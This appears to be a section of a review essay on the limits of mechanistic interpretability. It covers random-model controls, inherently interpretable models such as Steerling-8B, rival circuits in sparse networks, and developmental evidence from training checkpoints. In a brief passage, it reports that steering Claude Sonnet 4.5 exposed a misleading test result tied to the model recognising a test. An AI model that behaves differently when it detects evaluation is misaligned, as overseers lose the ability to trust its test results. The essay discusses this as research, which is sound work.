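In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) object to mechanistic interpretability as a whole. They argue that years of work have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field wrongly assumes that compact mechanisms can explain a system as complex as a large neural network. They wrote two months after Google DeepMind deprioritised sparse autoencoders, and shortly after Dario Amodei predicted an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

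The size of large language models gives these doubts some weight. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, as much as 16,000 books of a million characters each. Any account short enough to read must leave out nearly everything, and the omitted details may matter in unusual situations. Some critics go further and argue that certain systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. If an AI agent in a changing environment is such a system, even someone with perfect knowledge of its weights could not predict its behaviour without running it.

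However, a complex system can have simple regularities at a larger scale. Physicists can relate the pressure of a gas to its temperature without following each molecule. Similarly, interpretability researchers usually look for features and pathways rather than trying to describe every weight, and some of these descriptions remain true while the details change. For example, Pythia's method for choosing between two names stayed much the same as individual attention heads gained and lost their roles.

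Researchers could also still answer some questions about a model if its computation were irreducible. They can run the model as often as they like, and intervene by changing something in a run. For example, finding out whether a particular answer depends on the model recognising a test is much easier than predicting everything it will do.

The claim that interpretability research has provided no insight now looks too strong, since steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 exposed a misleading test result. But that success needed only a partial understanding of the model, so it is better evidence for the value of practical explanations than of complete ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is most convincing against the hope that explaining a whole model could rule out every dangerous behaviour.

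### Random controls and new predictions

One remedy for many of these problems is to run the same analysis on a system that can't contain the proposed mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the likelihood that some would pass by chance.

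The paper reproduces the problem in a version of BERT, an older language model, whose weights are entirely random. A probe on this network predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative with better than chance accuracy. A random network still passes on some information about which words it received, and a probe can learn to use it. A fair test therefore compares a probe on a trained model with the same probe on random versions of that model, because 50% accuracy is too low a baseline.

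Suppose a researcher compares a trained model with $B$ random ones, and $r$ of the random ones score at least as well. The probability of so high a rank by luck is

$$p = \frac{1 + r}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 random models matches the trained one, $p$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The size of the gap matters too. If the probe gets 90% on the trained model and around 80% on the random ones, training accounts for about 10 of the 40 points by which the probe beats guessing.

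Other controls randomise only one block of the network, shuffle the labels, or use a checkpoint from early in training. Some need at most one extra run, so they are practical for large models. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps fail a comparison with random models because they match those models perfectly, while the linear map on the largest model does much better after training than before.

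Comparing a trained model with a random one can't show which of two explanations is right if both fit only the trained model. *Dead Salmons* recommends different remedies depending on why several explanations fit. If many probes or dictionaries fit the same data, researchers can restrict the kinds of explanation they allow. If the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient, they need more targeted interventions. If several explanations still remain, researchers should report all of them. The paper exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, and lets researchers choose what to explain, as long as they state their choice.

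Researchers can also test an explanation by checking its predictions about new kinds of input. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model that gives "the doctor" a masculine form in Spanish. A neuron seems to cause this, but in the text used to study it, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could represent the profession, which would suggest bias, or the person's gender. More examples of the same kind would not settle which, so a researcher has to try women who are doctors and men who aren't.

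Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for assessing mechanistic claims on five dimensions, with a protocol for combining them. A shared standard would make it harder for researchers to rely on whichever score looks best, as they could with the autoencoder measures. Researchers can also meet a demanding standard, as Gao and colleagues did when they used their list-closing circuit to predict the full model's mistakes.

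## Does acting before or during training avoid the problem?

The networks in which Méloux and colleagues found so many explanations were all trained in the ordinary way, so the problem may lie in the training rather than the methods of analysis. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs argue that it does, because ordinary training rewards only good predictions. It doesn't favour internal units that people can name, or a sensible response when part of the input is missing. Post-hoc methods are designed to recover such structure on the assumption that it exists, so in their view better tools alone won't solve the problem.

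They add that many networks can fit the same data equally well by different mechanisms, so even a perfect explanation of one network would describe only what that training run happened to produce. They cite work by Brunet and colleagues in which models with nearly identical accuracy had contradictory explanations, with a feature counting for a result in one model and against it in another. Méloux and colleagues studied a somewhat different problem. Their XOR experiments found many explanations of a single network, whereas two networks with different mechanisms could each have exactly one correct explanation.

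### Five conditions for an explanation

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure makes certain explanations meet five conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | Design choice in Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output | A concept layer just before the final step |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an edit before anyone makes it | A linear final step |
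| Validity | Edits put the model into states that its training covered | Training on text with masked tokens |
| Interpretation | The description of each variable is accurate | Training data with concept labels |
| Coverage | The variables account for a stated share of the output | Penalties for relying on the residual |

Agreement has a precise form. If $\Delta\ell_y$ is the change in a token's score after an edit and $\hat\Delta\ell_y$ is the change that the explanation predicted, then

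$$|\Delta\ell_y - \hat\Delta\ell_y| \le \xi$$

for some tolerance $\xi$. A probe makes no such prediction.

The first three conditions concern cause and effect, and the last two concern meaning. A "sports" variable that also encodes gender could fully meet the first three and still fail on interpretation.

### What an exact split leaves open

Steerling-8B meets the agreement condition exactly for edits made in the concept layer, which establishes how a concept affects the score within that layer.

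However, an exact split doesn't require special training, because the residual makes the contributions from any list of concepts add up to the score. Suppose the score for "goal" is 2.8, of which "football" contributes 1.8 and the residual 1.0. With a different list, "ball games" might contribute 1.1, "competition" 0.9 and the residual 0.8, which also adds up to exactly 2.8. A researcher could do the same with an ordinary model by writing its last activations as sparse autoencoder features plus an error term.

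The special training adds labels that fix the concepts' intended meanings, and it pushes the model to use those concepts. Guide Labs also fixes the list of concepts before training, so explanations from every run use the same terms and are easier to compare across models. However, "football" could still contribute differently to "goal" in two runs, since each run produces its own directions and activations.

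To measure coverage, Madsen and colleagues calculate

$$\frac{|s_k| + |s_u|}{|s_k| + |s_u| + |s_\varepsilon|}$$

where $s_k$, $s_u$ and $s_\varepsilon$ are the contributions of the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual to a token's score. The average was 85.1% after the main phase of training and 89.3% after the model had learned to follow instructions. These figures include the unnamed concepts, so they overstate how much of a prediction people can read. Contributions can also cancel out. If the three parts contribute 5, −4 and 1, the measure gives 90%, although the total score is 2 and the residual supplies half of it.

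The arithmetic makes the division between named and unnamed concepts look clearer than it is. Madsen and colleagues say that separating the contributions of the two parts depends on the parts carrying linearly independent information. Where both carry the same information, the model could assign its contribution to either. Their measure of overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training.

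They limit their guarantee to specified questions about an output: which input tokens affected it, which concepts contributed, and which training passages resemble it. The guarantee doesn't cover how the backbone arrived at an activation of 0.9 for "football". To find out, a researcher would have to look for a circuit in a dense transformer, and several circuits might fit. Even the model's own steering method goes beyond the exact split, because it adds a concept's direction at several layers of the backbone and later layers transform the result.

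### Rival circuits in sparse models

A concept layer leaves the backbone dense, so sparse training might be a better way to reduce the number of possible circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers some theoretical support by showing that, under mild assumptions, superposition naturally produces many circuits for one task, with little overlap between them. If so, a model with less superposition should have fewer circuits.

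They also found such circuits in GPT-2 when it completed "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". After finding one circuit, they searched for another, penalising reuse of the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both chose the right name every time. When they removed either circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing between two names. They later found 20 circuits that did the task well.

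Each of the two circuits therefore passed a test of sufficiency and a test of necessity. This may sound contradictory, but a simple system can do the same:

$$A \text{ AND } (B \text{ OR } C)$$

The circuit containing $A$ and $B$ is sufficient, and so is the one containing $A$ and $C$. Removing either circuit stops the behaviour, because both contain $A$.

The 20 circuits may overstate how many routes GPT-2 normally uses. The search selected which connections to set to zero, and Drori showed with a nonsense task that this kind of search can assemble a circuit the model doesn't have. Some of the circuits may also be versions of the same computation, as Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded about those they found in Pythia models.

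The circuits that Gao and colleagues found in weight-sparse transformers passed the same two kinds of test, which don't rule out alternatives there either. Their circuit for closing lists initially contained some duplicate components, which they removed by hand before rescaling the ones they kept. They thought this was harmless here but warned that it could hide superposition. Keeping a different duplicate might have worked just as well, although the resulting circuit would probably have used the same algorithm.

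Méloux and colleagues counted every working circuit in small dense networks, but nobody seems to have done this for a weight-sparse transformer. The closest evidence comes from *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, in which Drori pruned one model 100 times. Of these attempts, 77 produced a circuit that met the target loss, and the circuits did not all follow the same rule for choosing the pronoun. Some may be the same circuit, so there may be fewer than 77 distinct circuits. Testing them on sentences with two names of the same gender would rule out many.

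Sparse activations don't remove every alternative either. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicted "eat" with 98% probability. A circuit of 11 neurons preserved 95% of that probability. With those neurons set to zero, "eat" still had about a fifth of its original probability, so other neurons could supply part of the answer.

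In this design, each MLP layer's output is the sum of what its active neurons write, so researchers know exactly which directions a post-hoc tool should find. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer, and gave both the correct number of features. On average, the closest direction in the transcoder had a similarity of 0.71 to the true one, compared with 0.47 for the autoencoder. Neither tool fully recovered the neurons, which supports the argument for building structure in, at least when the question is which parts a layer uses.

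### Training conditions and the number of explanations

Developers might also be able to reduce the number of explanations without making a model sparse. Méloux and colleagues tested several changes to training, using networks with three neurons in each hidden layer.

The most promising approach was to give the network more tasks. The researchers trained networks to compute between one and six logic gates at once, with shared inputs and a separate output for each gate. The number of explanations per gate fell significantly as they added gates, up to four, and then did not change significantly. They had expected a network with more tasks to use its neurons more efficiently, leaving fewer spare ones to support alternative explanations. Language models perform far more tasks, so each behaviour might have fewer explanations than the XOR results suggest. But the decline stopped at four tasks even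 in these tiny networks, so extrapolating would be risky.

Adding random noise to the training inputs had mixed effects.

| Average per network | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Working circuits | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| Interpretations per circuit | 2,270 | 16,400 |
| Total interpretations | 107,000 | 285,000 |
| Mappings that passed interchange interventions | 9.86 | 9.89 |

Adding noise during training cut the number of circuits by almost half but greatly increased the number of ways to interpret each one. Making some inputs much more common than others increased both the number of circuits and the total number of interpretations. Neither change significantly affected the number of mappings that passed interchange interventions, but training to a very low loss modestly reduced the number of algorithms that passed. In these experiments, using a stricter test made far more difference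 than changing the training.

The researchers also found multiple explanations in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate, so training for prediction is not the only source of the problem. Guide Labs could reply that nothing had encouraged those networks to be interpretable either, but the result suggests that networks commonly have several explanations unless something prevents it.

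### What a model's history can rule out

Developmental methods add evidence about how a model changed during training. Naomi Saphra, who studies this process in language models, argues in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* that it is hard to tell a useful explanation from a pleasing story without knowing how a model developed. She opens with the example of the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. For centuries, Europeans thought that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was showing hospitality to an honoured guest. The behaviour fits that story, but we explain it differently once we know how the cuckoo evolved to exploit other birds.

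Saphra's own research shows how checkpoints can help. She and her co-authors trained text classifiers from different random seeds and found that the finished models fell into clusters that generalised differently. This was compatible with some runs having become trapped in separate regions of the loss landscape, but also with all the runs heading to the same place at different speeds. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more closely connected to it as training continued, so runs could become trapped. Some other models moved to the better cluster, so slower training explained part of the pattern.

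Saphra also thinks causal tests on a finished model can mislead. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she gives the example of a neuron whose removal makes a model bad at French. The neuron might handle French, or it might interact strongly with the rest of the model, so that removing it causes wider damage. If a structure is responsible for an ability, she expects the two to appear together during training. She also recommends comparing many runs that differ only in random seed, because a structure and a behaviour that go together across runs are more likely to be linked.

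Suppose a model suddenly becomes good at closing quotations at step 10,000, and a researcher suspects that two attention heads are involved. One begins copying the type of quotation mark at that step, and the other only at step 30,000. The later head can't have caused the original improvement. But it could be responsible for the ability in the finished model, because one head can take over another's function during training, and the earlier head might no longer have a function. The timing is therefore better evidence about how the ability arose than about how the model works now.

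Several explanations could still fit a model even with a complete set of checkpoints. In the system $A$ AND ($B$ OR $C$), $B$ and $C$ might form at the same step, so their timing would not favour either. Two descriptions of one neuron, such as "both inputs are on" and "not both" with 0 and 1 exchanged, would fit equally well at every checkpoint. A researcher also has to identify a structure before she can date it, which requires the same tests she would use on a finished model. To measure how much the training history helps, she could list every explanation of an XOR network at each checkpoint and count how many remain valid from the moment the network learns the task.

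Saphra accepts that causal claims require interventions. Researchers can intervene during training as well as afterwards. When they prevented image classifiers from forming neurons that respond to only one class, performance improved, which showed that the classifiers don't need these neurons.

Biderman and colleagues add that an explanation of a training process can apply to any model the process produces. This partly answers Guide Labs' concern about explaining one arbitrary model. But they warn that someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without understanding its cause, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the explanation behind it is right.

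Outside researchers often can't make these comparisons for the most capable models. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that even companies that give some access to a model's internals rarely share training checkpoints, and that access to more than one run of a large model is even rarer.
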